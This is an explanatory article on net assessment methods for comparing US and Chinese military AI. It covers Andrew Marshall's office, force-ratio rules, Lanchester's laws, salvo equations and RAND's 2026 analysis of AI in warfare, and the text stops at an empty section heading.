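# Net assessment methods for comparing national military AI capabilities

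## What net assessment is, and why military AI is hard to compare

Net assessment compares rivals' military strength as it would count in a contest between them. It covers what each side owns, how each would fight, where one is strong and the other weak, and how these change over years or decades. The term comes from the United States Department of Defense, where the economist Andrew Marshall directed an Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. During the Cold War, the office compared American forces with Soviet ones, and it later turned to China. Interest in assessing artificial intelligence (AI) this way is newer. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, urged American policymakers to prioritize a net assessment of China's military AI. Most published comparisons concern the United States and China.

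An assessor judges a military balance, meaning the relative ability of two sides to achieve their aims by force in a stated scenario. The scenario specifies the place, the time, each side's aims and what each starts with. The United States and China have one balance in a blockade of Taiwan and another in a land war in Korea, though they own the same weapons in both. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, collects definitions from people who worked in Marshall's office. Eliot Cohen's, the shortest, is "the appraisal of military balances". Stephen Rosen emphasized interaction, meaning how two national security establishments act on each other in peace and war. Rosen's version suits AI better because so much depends on how an opponent responds.

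### Neither an intelligence estimate nor systems analysis

The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken likens the "net" in net assessment to the "net" in net profit, which is a firm's revenue minus its costs. An intelligence estimate describes the opponent, called "Red" in American military jargon, while a net assessment compares Red with one's own side, "Blue", to find the difference between them.

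*Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) explains that defence ministries often fail to compare the two sides because large organisations split big problems into pieces. In the United States, the intelligence agencies study the adversary (Red), the military plans for its own forces (Blue), and each guards its secrets. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because nobody had told them that the engines of the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. A handful of intelligence officials knew this but could not say so, and Pentagon officials who read RAND's analyses had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

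Systems analysis, also related to net assessment, helps a government choose among its own options, such as which mix of bombers and missiles would be most effective against a likely enemy within a given budget. Marshall respected this work, and thought in 1966 that such studies held the most sophisticated estimates of military power then available. But the method needs a well-structured problem, and as Bracken notes, it rarely allowed for bureaucratic behaviour. For example, Soviet design bureaus with political clout received a disproportionate share of the money. An analyst who assumed that Moscow was optimising its arsenal against American weaknesses would have read strategy into decisions that mostly reflected patronage.

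Net assessment is also supposed to stop at diagnosis. Marshall said it should show each side's efficiencies and advantages without recommending force levels. Defence Connect's *What would the Pentagon’s Yoda have said about the Defence Strategic Review*, a commentary on Australian defence planning, attributes this limit to the method's heavy reliance on expert judgement, which lets anyone who wants a particular weapon bend the assessment towards it. The office did not always follow the rule against recommendations. According to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, it championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for war with China that would open with strikes to blind China's long-range radar.

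### Marshall's problem

Military capabilities are hard to compare because military strength has no unit of measurement. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that it meant little to say American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960, because other countries' forces had grown too. A useful estimate would assess how well one country's forces could deal with another's in a range of contingencies. Most published estimates instead listed men, divisions and ships, which Marshall called an evasion of the problem.

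Geography alone can make such a list misleading, because a table of divisions doesn't show how many units each country can keep supplied in a given place. Marshall described one attempt to account for this, a map of "iso-support" lines for the United States and China. Each line joined the places where a country could keep a given number of units supplied at a standard level of activity over the existing transport routes. The line where the two countries were equal ran rather far into the Asian mainland, and even on India's northern borders the Americans were better placed than many people supposed.

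Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if country A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. For example, A's submarines might be able to starve B, and B's army might be able to overrun C, but A might pose no threat to C because C is landlocked and mountainous. If such cases are common, no single ranking of countries by strength can be right for every pair.

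The outcome of a war also depends on how well each side uses its forces. Readers tend to expect a stalemate when numbers are equal, and Marshall cited the German victory over France and Britain in 1940 as a counterexample. The Germans had better force employment, meaning tactics, training, coordination and command. The feasible calculations assumed that both sides would be equally skilled, which Marshall thought was usually far from true in war. A sound method would have to allow for "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". Counting forces still has some value, though. Skypek, who also cites 1940, adds that states with larger forces have won most of their wars against states with smaller ones.

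Marshall's remaining worry was forecasting an opponent's forces. Most of a military budget continues what earlier budgets began, so forces change slowly enough to forecast about four or five years ahead. Beyond that, Marshall thought, an analyst would need to know how military bureaucracies make decisions, and nobody knew enough about this.

Official doctrine, a military's teaching on how it intends to fight, was a poor guide to how its forces would change. Soviet military journals were stagnant under Stalin, yet almost all the major new weapons programmes began in those years, including the atomic bomb and missiles. After Stalin's death the journals filled with debate, but the forces barely changed. Games were also a poor guide. When RAND staff planned Soviet and American forces in games, they scrapped old equipment faster and spent more sensibly than real ministries did.

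A proper estimate needs descriptions of both sides' forces and a way to work out what would happen if they met in a given contingency. Marshall had no general method for working out the outcome, and said that even defining an adequate measure of military power looked hard.

The practice that Marshall later built examined the problem from several angles but did not fully solve it. Skypek, following Cohen, names four pillars of a net assessment: long-term trends, doctrine, asymmetries between the competitors, and scenarios for testing the resulting ideas.

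### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon created the post of director on paper in December 1971. For a time, the White House planned to produce its own national net assessments through the National Security Council, whose staff Marshall joined in 1972, but that effort stalled. *Program for National Net Assessment*, a White House staff memo from about 1973, blames bureaucratic obstacles and suggests giving up if nothing well organised begins within a couple of months. Marshall moved to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1973.

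The office stayed small, with about a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million to $20 million a year. It sent its findings straight to the department's leaders so that nobody in between could soften them. Its admirers mainly cite its work on China. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) credits it with concluding in the 1990s that China intended to build the means to overturn the American-led order, when most of Washington expected China to become a partner. That is one success chosen by a friendly writer, and much of the office's output remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it was right. Senator Chuck Grassley called it "wasteful and ineffective". Other critics said it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to study wars in the distant future.

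On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, which reassigned all the staff and cancelled the related contracts (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in another form. In October 2025, the Washington Post reported that he had restored it at a lower rank. It also has a smaller budget.

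Its current status is less clear. Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the department's own register, is current to August 2026. It places the director's post among "former and disestablished positions", lists James Baker as the last director, with his term ending on the day of the abolition, and does not mention a restoration. The two accounts are compatible if the new office has a head too junior for the register, whose compilers say it is not comprehensive. Probably a reduced office survives, and its head is no longer the secretary's principal adviser on these questions. Britain has a counterpart, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, which its Ministry of Defence set up in 2022.

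Congress has meanwhile given part of the work on AI to others. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the AI provisions of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. One provision requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to assess where adversaries' AI is heading in technology, operations and doctrine, to study how advanced AI would affect the department's own operations, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee must therefore study both Red and Blue, which is the right starting point. But the tasks the paper lists do not include assessing how the two would fare against each other, and the law provides no dedicated staff or money. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee had met.

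### Why AI resists counting

An analyst assessing the nuclear balance can start by counting warheads, but AI has no equivalent starting point because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that is built into other systems. The same image-recognition software might guide a drone, sort satellite photographs or look for cracks in an engine. Net assessments have usually covered either a region or a domain such as sea, air or space, and AI is neither. An analyst who counts "AI-enabled drones" is mostly measuring airframes, warheads and radios.

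Software is also cheap to copy. An additional tank costs about as much as the one before it, but an additional copy of a trained model costs almost nothing beyond the chip that runs it. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the effort or skill behind them. A rival can also steal a model, or download one that its makers have released, without paying to train it. Copies are also hard to see. Satellites can count ships and missile launchers, but two drones that look identical from above may carry very different software.

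Much of the technology belongs to civilian companies, and CNAS observed in 2023 that the major advances had so far come largely in the civilian sector. How much of it a military can use depends on contracts, law and willingness to cooperate. Chinese officials say that their policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military development, gives China an edge, but CNAS considers that uncertain. In the United States, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026. Marshall had seen an earlier form of this problem in studies that measured "military potential" by manpower and industrial capacity. He thought such figures could go into an estimate of power but did not measure the likely outcome of a war.

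The performance of AI depends more on its data and conditions of use than that of most weapons. A missile flies roughly as far over one country as over another, but software that has learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do badly in snow, with a different camera, or after the enemy repaints its tanks. Because the enemy chooses some of these conditions, Marshall's point about relative power applies even to a single component, whose error rate depends on who is trying to fool it.

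Finally, models go out of date in months. The same defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the framework is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments not until January 2028, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. Such rapid change also weakens Marshall's rule that inertia makes the next four or five years fairly predictable. The rule still holds for ships, aircraft and the habits of officers, but a ship's software can change between voyages, so a forecast of military AI has to combine things that change at very different speeds.

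### Five links from inputs to effect

No single number is enough to compare military AI, so it helps to trace the technology through five stages: inputs, models, fielded systems, use by units, and effect on an opponent. Inputs are the resources that could produce military AI, such as money, talent, data and compute (the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that trains and runs models). A fielded system is one that units have received and use, not a prototype, a purchase request or a demonstration. The effect is the change in the opponent's ability to achieve its goals in the scenario.

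An indicator is anything measurable that analysts take as a sign of strength. Its predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome it is supposed to measure. Outsiders find most of their indicators at the first two links, but the outcome is at the fifth.

One example is AI-aided target recognition, software that searches drone or satellite images and points out possible targets to a human operator. One side might want it for finding mobile missile launchers.

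| Link | What an analyst could measure | What could break before the next link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Chips, engineers, money, labelled images of launchers | The chips serve civilian customers; the images show launchers on parade and never under camouflage |
| Models | Share of launchers found and rate of false alarms on test images | The model is too large for the drone's processor; the test images do not resemble the battlefield |
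| Fielded systems | Number of units with the current version; results of field trials | Operators lack training or trust; radio links cannot carry the images |
| Use by units | Share of missions that use the software; minutes from image to decision | No weapon is in range; the launcher has moved; the target was a decoy |
| Effect on an opponent | Launchers destroyed or kept in hiding, compared with a similar fight without the software | The opponent adapts, and the measurement goes out of date |

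Evidence gets scarcer further down the table, and it has recently become scarcer for American fielded systems. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending the public reports on its weapons tests.

An invented example shows how a good result at the second link can mislead. Suppose the software examines 100,000 small patches of ground, of which 20 contain a launcher. It finds 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty patches. The operators receive 19 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 54 is real. Perhaps they can dismiss most of the false ones at a glance, as rocks or lorries. Now suppose the software stays the same but the opponent puts out 200 good decoys. If these fool the software as often as real launchers trigger it, they add 190 alerts that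 the operators can't dismiss at a glance, ten for every real launcher found.

The later links can matter more than the model. Suppose side A's software recognises 95% of launchers, 60% of the units that need it have it, those units use it on 70% of missions, and a strike arrives before the launcher moves 30% of the time. If the stages are independent, the shares multiply:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.12

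Side A hits about 12% of the launchers it might have hit. Side B has a worse model that recognises only 85%, but 90% of its units have the software, they use it on 90% of missions, and half the strikes arrive in time:

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

B does nearly three times as well. If A improves its model from 95% to 99%, its total rises by only half a percentage point. Getting strikes there in time twice as often would double its total.

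In practice, the stages affect each other. Operators who get many false alarms will switch the software off, so a fault in the model later lowers the rate of use. Use also affects the model, because units that use a system find its mistakes and can send back the images needed to correct them. Hlad (2026), in *Treat operational feedback as a strategic resource, new paper argues*, describes a similar proposal for the military to treat software as a capability in continuous development, never as a finished product. A side that starts with the worse model may soon catch up if it sends the model's mistakes back to the programmers every week.

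## Force ratios, weapon scores and equations of combat

The simplest way to judge a military balance is to count both sides' forces and compare the totals. Armies have long paired this count with the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, because defenders can dig in, choose their ground and shoot from cover. If a rule like this were reliable, assessors of military AI would only need to check whether an invader had three times as many drones as its neighbour.

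### The three-to-one rule

Anyone who uses the rule has to decide where to count forces. Suppose an attacker has 60 divisions and a defender has 50, spread evenly over the ten sectors of a front. Overall, the attacker has an advantage of only 1.2 to 1. But it can match the defender's five divisions in each of nine sectors and send its other 15 against the tenth, for a local advantage of three to one. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how soon the defender notices and how quickly it can move reserves, which a count of divisions doesn't measure.

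In the 1980s the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more ground forces in Europe than NATO, but far less than three times as many. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that a Soviet invasion would not win quickly, contrary to common belief. According to Wikipedia's article on his paper, *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, he argued that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Pact would mobilise too slowly, and that NATO could use built-up areas to halt an advance. Mearsheimer applied the three-to-one rule to local battles, arguing that the Pact would need that ratio wherever it tried to break through and that NATO could usually prevent the Pact from achieving it.

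Joshua Epstein, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, rejected the rule, and he and Mearsheimer argued about it in the spring 1988 and spring 1989 issues of *International Security*. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes a dispute centred on historical data. Epstein cited research by Trevor Dupuy, who had compiled figures on past battles, as evidence against the rule. Mearsheimer questioned both the figures and Dupuy's conclusions. Dupuy defended them in his own article, after which the editors ended the exchange.

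The two men disagreed partly because they meant different things by the rule. Mearsheimer defended it as a rough guide to breakthrough battles between armies of similar quality. Under that definition, a much better army winning an attack with fewer troops is not evidence against the rule. But the rule is also less useful, because an assessor must already know that the two armies are about equally good, which is often in dispute.

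Epstein also complained that a ratio leaves out time, movement and air power. Mearsheimer had left out aircraft on purpose because he thought they would favour NATO and only strengthen his conclusion. Epstein's alternative, the adaptive dynamic model, follows a war day by day. Each side has a daily rate of loss it will accept. When the defender's losses exceed that rate, it falls back, which gives up ground but slows the fighting and so reduces losses. The attacker presses harder while its own losses are acceptable and eases off when they are not. Aircraft also destroy ground forces on both sides. The model forecasts each side's losses and how much ground the defender gives up.

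This is much closer to what Marshall wanted from an estimate of military power, because each side reacts to the other. It also needs more numbers, including loss thresholds, which nobody could observe in peacetime. Later evidence has not supported either approach. The Dupuy Institute cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's observation that nobody has found empirical support for the three-to-one rule or for the equations of combat described below. Even a sound rule depends on accurate inputs, and White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, judged that some of Mearsheimer's statements about NATO's capability were clearly wrong.

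### Turning unlike weapons into one number

Counting divisions raises another difficulty, because Soviet and American divisions had different weapons in different quantities. In 1974 the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency produced a scoring system to deal with this, called WEI/WUV ("weapon effectiveness indices" and "weighted unit values"). The agency sorted weapons into categories such as tanks, artillery and small arms, and scored each weapon against a standard one in its category. A tank with an index of 1.1 counted as 10% better than the standard tank. Military judges then decided how much a weapon in one category was worth compared with one in another.

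Here is how the arithmetic works, with invented weights. Suppose a tank is worth 100 points, a howitzer 90 and a rifle 1. A division has 300 tanks with an index of 1.1, 100 standard howitzers and 8,000 standard rifles:

(300 × 1.1 × 100) + (100 × 90) + (8,000 × 1) = 50,000

If a standard American armoured division scores 62,500 points, this one is worth 0.8 "armoured division equivalents". An analyst can add up such figures for a whole alliance, and Mearsheimer used them to compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact.

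Adding the scores together ignores how weapons depend on one another. This division could trade all its howitzers and rifles for 155 more tanks and keep the same score, even though tanks without infantry or artillery support are very vulnerable in a town or a forest. The scores also left out supplies, training, terrain, fixed-wing aircraft and force employment. They came largely from officers' judgement, so a precise-looking total such as 0.8 could be no more reliable than those officers' opinions.

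AI would make the scoring system harder to maintain. The agency could leave a tank's index unchanged for years, but an accurate score for a drone would need a date, a software version and a description of the enemy's jammers.

### Lanchester's two laws

Scores and ratios describe forces before a battle. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces destroy each other over time, and most later mathematical models of combat derive from them. In these equations, Blue has B units and Red has R units. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units an hour, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units an hour.

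Lanchester's square law covers aimed fire, where everyone can see a target and moves on to another once it is destroyed. The losses on each side depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

Red's losses per hour = b × B

Blue's losses per hour = r × R

Dividing the first line by the second shows how many units Red loses for each one Blue loses, which is bB / rR. So at any moment, rR times Red's small loss equals bB times Blue's small loss. Adding up all the small losses since the start of the battle (this is the integration step, and it produces the squares) gives

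r × (R₀² − R²) = b × (B₀² − B²)

where R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. Blue wins if bB₀² is greater than rR₀². Effectiveness counts once and numbers count twice, because a larger force has more shooters and also gives the enemy more targets to work through.

The linear law covers fire into an area by gunners who cannot see what they are hitting. The more enemies there are in the area, the more of them each shell destroys, so losses depend on the number of shooters multiplied by the number of targets:

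Red's losses per hour = b × B × R

Blue's losses per hour = r × R × B

The constants b and r now measure the rate of destruction per target present. B × R cancels out in the division, so Red always loses b/r units for each one Blue loses, no matter how many are left. Blue wins if bB₀ is greater than rR₀. The same law describes a series of duels, such as swordsmen fighting one against one in a narrow pass, where extra men have to wait their turn.

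If 100 Blue units, each four times as effective as a Red unit, fight 300 Red units, the two laws predict different winners. Under the square law, Red's strength is 300² = 90,000 and Blue's is 4 × 100² = 40,000, so Red wins with √(90,000 − 40,000), or about 224, units left. Under the linear law, Blue's strength is 4 × 100 = 400 and Red's is 300. Blue loses one unit for every four it destroys, so it wins with 25 left.

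The same forces with the same weapons produce opposite winners. Only the assumption about how they exchange fire has changed.

Blue can lose even if each of its units is four times as effective as a Red unit. Suppose 100 Blue units fight 300 Red units. Each Red unit destroys one Blue unit every 100 hours, and each Blue unit destroys four Red units in that time. In the first hour, Blue destroys about four units and loses three. But Blue has lost 3% of its force and Red has lost 1.3%, so Blue's fire weakens faster. After about 40 hours, Blue has no units left.

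The two laws also give different advice about what to buy:

| Change to Blue's force | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Red wins with 224 left | Blue wins with 25 left |
| Make each unit twice as effective | Red wins with 100 left | Blue wins with about 62 left |
| Double the number of units | Blue wins with 132 left | Blue wins with 125 left |

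In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) traces the three-to-one rule to Lanchester's work. That is doubtful, because the number three has no special role in either Lanchester's square law or his linear law. To derive the rule, an analyst has to assume that each defender is worth nine attackers under the square law, or three under the linear law.

### Where AI enters the equations

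AI could change the number of units, because an aircraft that flies itself needs no pilot, and one operator may be able to supervise several drones. It could also change how effective each unit is. NDU Press (2026) describes software that Ukraine has reportedly put on drones to overcome Russian jamming. A human pilot flies the drone to the edge of the jammed area, and a computer vision model then locks onto the target in the camera image and steers the rest of the way. A larger share of the drones then reach their targets.

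Even a simple algorithm can make a force more effective. NDU Press gives an example from the Second World War, when British controllers used a geometric rule, the "Tizzy angle", to direct fighters towards German bombers. When they knew the bombers' altitude, the interception rate rose to about 90%. A count of British fighters would not have shown this improvement.

Software may matter most in finding targets. Suppose a unit takes 50 minutes to find a target and 10 to destroy it, so it destroys one an hour. If AI halves the shooting time, the rate rises by only 9%, whereas cutting the search to 10 minutes triples it. An assessor therefore needs to know which step took longest before AI was added.

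Search also affects which law applies. The linear law applies when units spend most of their time searching and targets get harder to find as fewer remain, because losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters. Good sensors on both sides move a battle towards the square law, which gives more weight to numbers, and good hiding moves it back towards the linear law.

The two sides can also fight under different conditions. In the earlier example of 100 Blue units against 300 Red ones, suppose Blue can still see Red but Red has to fire blindly into the area where Blue is hiding. Red's fire is as effective as before at first, but becomes less so as Blue's numbers fall. Red still wins, but with 100 units left instead of 224. If hiding also halves the rate at which Red's fire destroys Blue units, Blue wins with about 44 left. Under the ordinary square law, Red would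 still win after the same halving.

Davis argues that Lanchester's equations fit drones badly because they describe continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets and shells each do a little damage. Drones resemble missiles. They arrive in groups, guide themselves or take guidance after launch, do concentrated damage, and can be shot down on the way. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote separate "salvo equations" for this kind of combat:

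ships lost = (accurate missiles − missiles the defender stops) / hits needed to disable a ship

If four ships can each stop three missiles and two hits disable a ship, the first 12 missiles do no damage, the next four disable two ships, and another four disable the rest. Two small boats with ten missiles each could therefore disable the whole squadron if they fired first. But if better software let each ship stop five missiles, the same 20 would do no damage. A modest improvement in a defensive algorithm matters far more than either of Lanchester's laws would predict when the number of incoming missiles is close to the number the ships can stop, but it may make no difference when the attack is much larger or smaller.

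Hughes found that a navy should spread its strength across more, less capable ships, although he had set out to show the opposite. Davis applies both the salvo equations and Lanchester's laws to the war in Ukraine. At a distance, where drones can find and strike any large group of soldiers, the salvo equations favour spreading out. Forces should mass only once they have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, and only for the short time it takes to seize an objective. Lanchester's laws still hold in that fight. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, but argues that drone swarms used with a clear plan can make offensives viable again. If both are right, the side with greater numbers still wins, provided those numbers are made up of machines its commander is willing to lose.

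### RAND's four competitions

The most direct recent use of these equations for AI is RAND's January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They call their assessment preliminary and conclude that the American military should use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

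Only the first contest comes with a battle calculation. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, a press account of the report, gives the numbers. One air force has 300 excellent autonomous fighters that destroy nine enemies for every loss. The other has 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters have a fighting strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The formula therefore predicts that the drones win with about 304 left.

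The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945. Burdette and colleagues estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. They suggest this is probably about the largest advantage anyone could get against a sophisticated opponent. Since the square root of nine is three, an air force with more than three times as many aircraft could overcome it.

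The report's argument about AI depends on cost. A J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The drone needs no cockpit, life support or trained pilot, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. A side could therefore field three drones for every J-20 at about 64% of the J-20s' cost. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than its opponent, but with AI it might spend less.

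CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* cites a 1979 study by the Pentagon official Norman Augustine, who found that the cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. After a tenfold rise, a fixed budget buys a tenth as many aircraft, and under the square law each one would have to be 100 times as effective to keep the force equally strong.

The RAND result depends heavily on the choice of law. Under the linear law, the 300 fighters count as 2,700 against 950 drones and win with about 194 left. With equal budgets, a J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as one of the drones to be worth its price under the square law (4.7 squared), but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. An advantage of nine to one falls between these, so which aircraft an analyst recommends would depend on the law chosen, even if every price and kill rate were known exactly.

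The square law also assumes that all 950 drones can fight at once. If runways, tankers or radio channels limit the attacker to three equal waves, the fighters meet about 317 drones at a time, defeat each wave in turn, and finish with about 238 of the original 300. Jamming could also change the winner. The attacker needs more than 900 drones to win, so it loses narrowly if jamming brings down 6% of the 950 before the battle starts. In RAND's favor, the price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,410 drones rather than 950. The attacker could then lose more than a third of its drones before the fight and still win under the square law.

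The Me 262 is also only one case, and an unusual one. Allied pilots learned to attack the jets during takeoff and landing, when they were slow and nearly helpless. A lethality ratio does not capture that kind of adaptation. The tactic also suggests that robotic aircraft could be most vulnerable on the ground.

Chinese military writers have used the same equation. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, that cites the square law to argue that swarms of cheap drones could replace some expensive precision weapons. According to the article, this depends on mass production, cost control, and logistics that keep new drones arriving, and people remain essential for planning and for responding to surprises. A month later, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop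 and colleagues, 2026) proposed cheap drones as a way for the United States to defeat an opponent with larger forces.

If both countries try to outnumber each other in drones, Lanchester's square law favours the one that builds and replaces them faster, so production capacity becomes a better indicator of advantage than software quality. A calculation for one side's purchases can easily miss this because it holds the opponent's force fixed.

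#### Hiding, command and cyber

On hiding and finding, Burdette and colleagues expect that AI could make the battlefield more confusing, even though it can process satellite images and radar returns faster than any analyst. They describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deception and would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, time movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had already used the phrase for automated planners that would make expensive sensors useless by filling them with data that neither people nor AI could interpret.

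As supporting evidence, the report correctly notes that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns worst cases and exact answers. Delivery companies plan routes every day although the general problem is NP-hard, because a good approximate answer is enough, and a commander looking for missile launchers may not need a perfect picture either. But an enemy with cheap decoys deliberately makes the problem harder, so the worst cases may turn up more often in war than in delivery planning. The report's simpler point, that no AI can analyse information it does not have, holds regardless.

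*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how the PLA is already training troops in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk into an opponent's data, and to notice when their own machines are wrong.

Burdette and colleagues expect mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, to survive rather than give way to a single AI general or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Even with faster computers at both ends, headquarters and the units at the front would each know things that the other does not. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, also treat this difference in knowledge as basic to mission command, and they want AI to condense the reports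 going up and the guidance coming down. The RAND finding assumes that the connection between front and headquarters stays imperfect, which is reasonable against an enemy with jammers but may be less so in a small operation with secure links.

The cyber finding is more hopeful for defenders. Today an attacker needs only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. If AI helps programmers write code with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit. But the AI tools that guard a network can also be attacked, and an intruder who takes one over may gain access to everything it watches.

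These three contests have no equivalent of Lanchester's laws, and the conclusions rest on argument. The same is true of other work on cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments from earlier studies about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, then brainstorms how AI might affect each one. It acknowledges that it probably missed some aspects. This is a sensible start, but it cannot show how much an improvement in defensive AI is worth compared with, say, another hundred drones.

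### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the numbers for AI in these models are assumptions. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) gave players vehicles with "postulated" AI capabilities, meaning that the designers decided what the AI could do. That was reasonable for exploring tactics, but forecasting a winner requires measured values from trials and combat reports.

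Older parts of combat models have also matched history poorly. The Dupuy Institute tested a RAND model's assumption about loss ratios against data from past battles. It compared the share of its force that each side lost, and excluded a few extreme cases. If the ratios had been spread evenly over their range, 51% of the remaining 92 battles would have had a ratio between one half and two, but only 19% did. The institute concluded that the data did not support the assumption and indicated the opposite.

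Cost comparisons can hide assumptions in the same way. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, would pay for more than 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successes. Small Wars Journal (2026), which puts the price of an FPV drone at about €1,000, calls this kind of argument compelling "at first glance". The argument leaves out the people who fly the drones and the lorries that carry them. It also assumes a fixed success rate, although a single new jammer could lower the rate for all 130 drones at once. If the rate fell below one in 130, a Javelin that always hit would be the better purchase.

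Adaptation is the hardest of these factors to model. CNAS (2024) found that drones had not given either side in Ukraine a decisive advantage, partly because each side copied the other's innovations so quickly. In Lanchester's equations, this means b and r rise together. If both double, the winner stays the same and the battle ends in half the time. An assessor who noticed only one side's improvement could wrongly predict that it would win.

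A model with fixed effectiveness values can also predict the wrong winner if effectiveness changes during the battle, even if its values were correct at the start. Suppose an AI system makes each of the 100 Blue units 12 times as effective as a Red unit. Under the square law, Blue should now defeat the 300 Red units with 50 left. But suppose Red finds a way to fool the system after losing its first 50 units, which halves Blue's effectiveness. Blue still has about 88 units at that point, but it loses, and Red finishes with about 127.

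Modellers have a good reply to much of this criticism. Every forecast of a war contains assumptions about effectiveness, supply and the enemy's reactions. A general who relies on experience makes them too, but leaves them unstated. An equation makes them explicit, so others can change them and see how the result changes. For example, a reader who shares the objections above to RAND's 950 drones can use a calculator to try three waves instead of one. Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) identified some of their own model's simplifications in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*. They studied a game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and listed what a more realistic version should include, such as sensors that a player can use repeatedly and missiles that run out. The alternatives to such models have not done better either. Biddle, who objects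 that modellers hold force employment constant or leave it out, also calls the record of predictions based on force employment poor.

The reply works only if analysts vary the assumptions, including the choice of law. A study could try every drone price from €500 to €5,000 and every hit rate from 1% to 50%, and still mislead if all of its runs used the square law. Analysts can often learn more by working backwards to find what would have to be true for the other side to win. In the RAND case, with 950 drones, jamming would have to bring down about one in 19 of them before the fight, and analysts can check on a test range whether it does.

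## Long-term trend studies and operational scorecards

Lanchester's equations take the size and quality of each force as given. A defence planner also needs to know how both will change, because a submarine ordered today may serve for 30 years, and the opponent will spend those years looking for ways to counter it. Trend-based assessment tries to describe that change. It uses calculations where they help, but most of the work is deciding what to measure and how to interpret the trends.

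A December 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compared this approach with a more conventional one. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, the summary by Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, describes the conventional analyst as setting a requirement, such as a number of warheads or a ratio of forces, and then trying to meet it. The net assessor accepts uncertainty, looks decades ahead and treats the competition as a continuing process. Participants recalled that conventional analysts had often dismissed early predictions of China's rise because the predictions did not fit the figures of the day. That is a fair warning, but people remember long-range forecasts that came true better than those that failed, such as the expectation of many Americans in the 1980s that Japan's economy would overtake theirs.

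### Building an assessment, step by step

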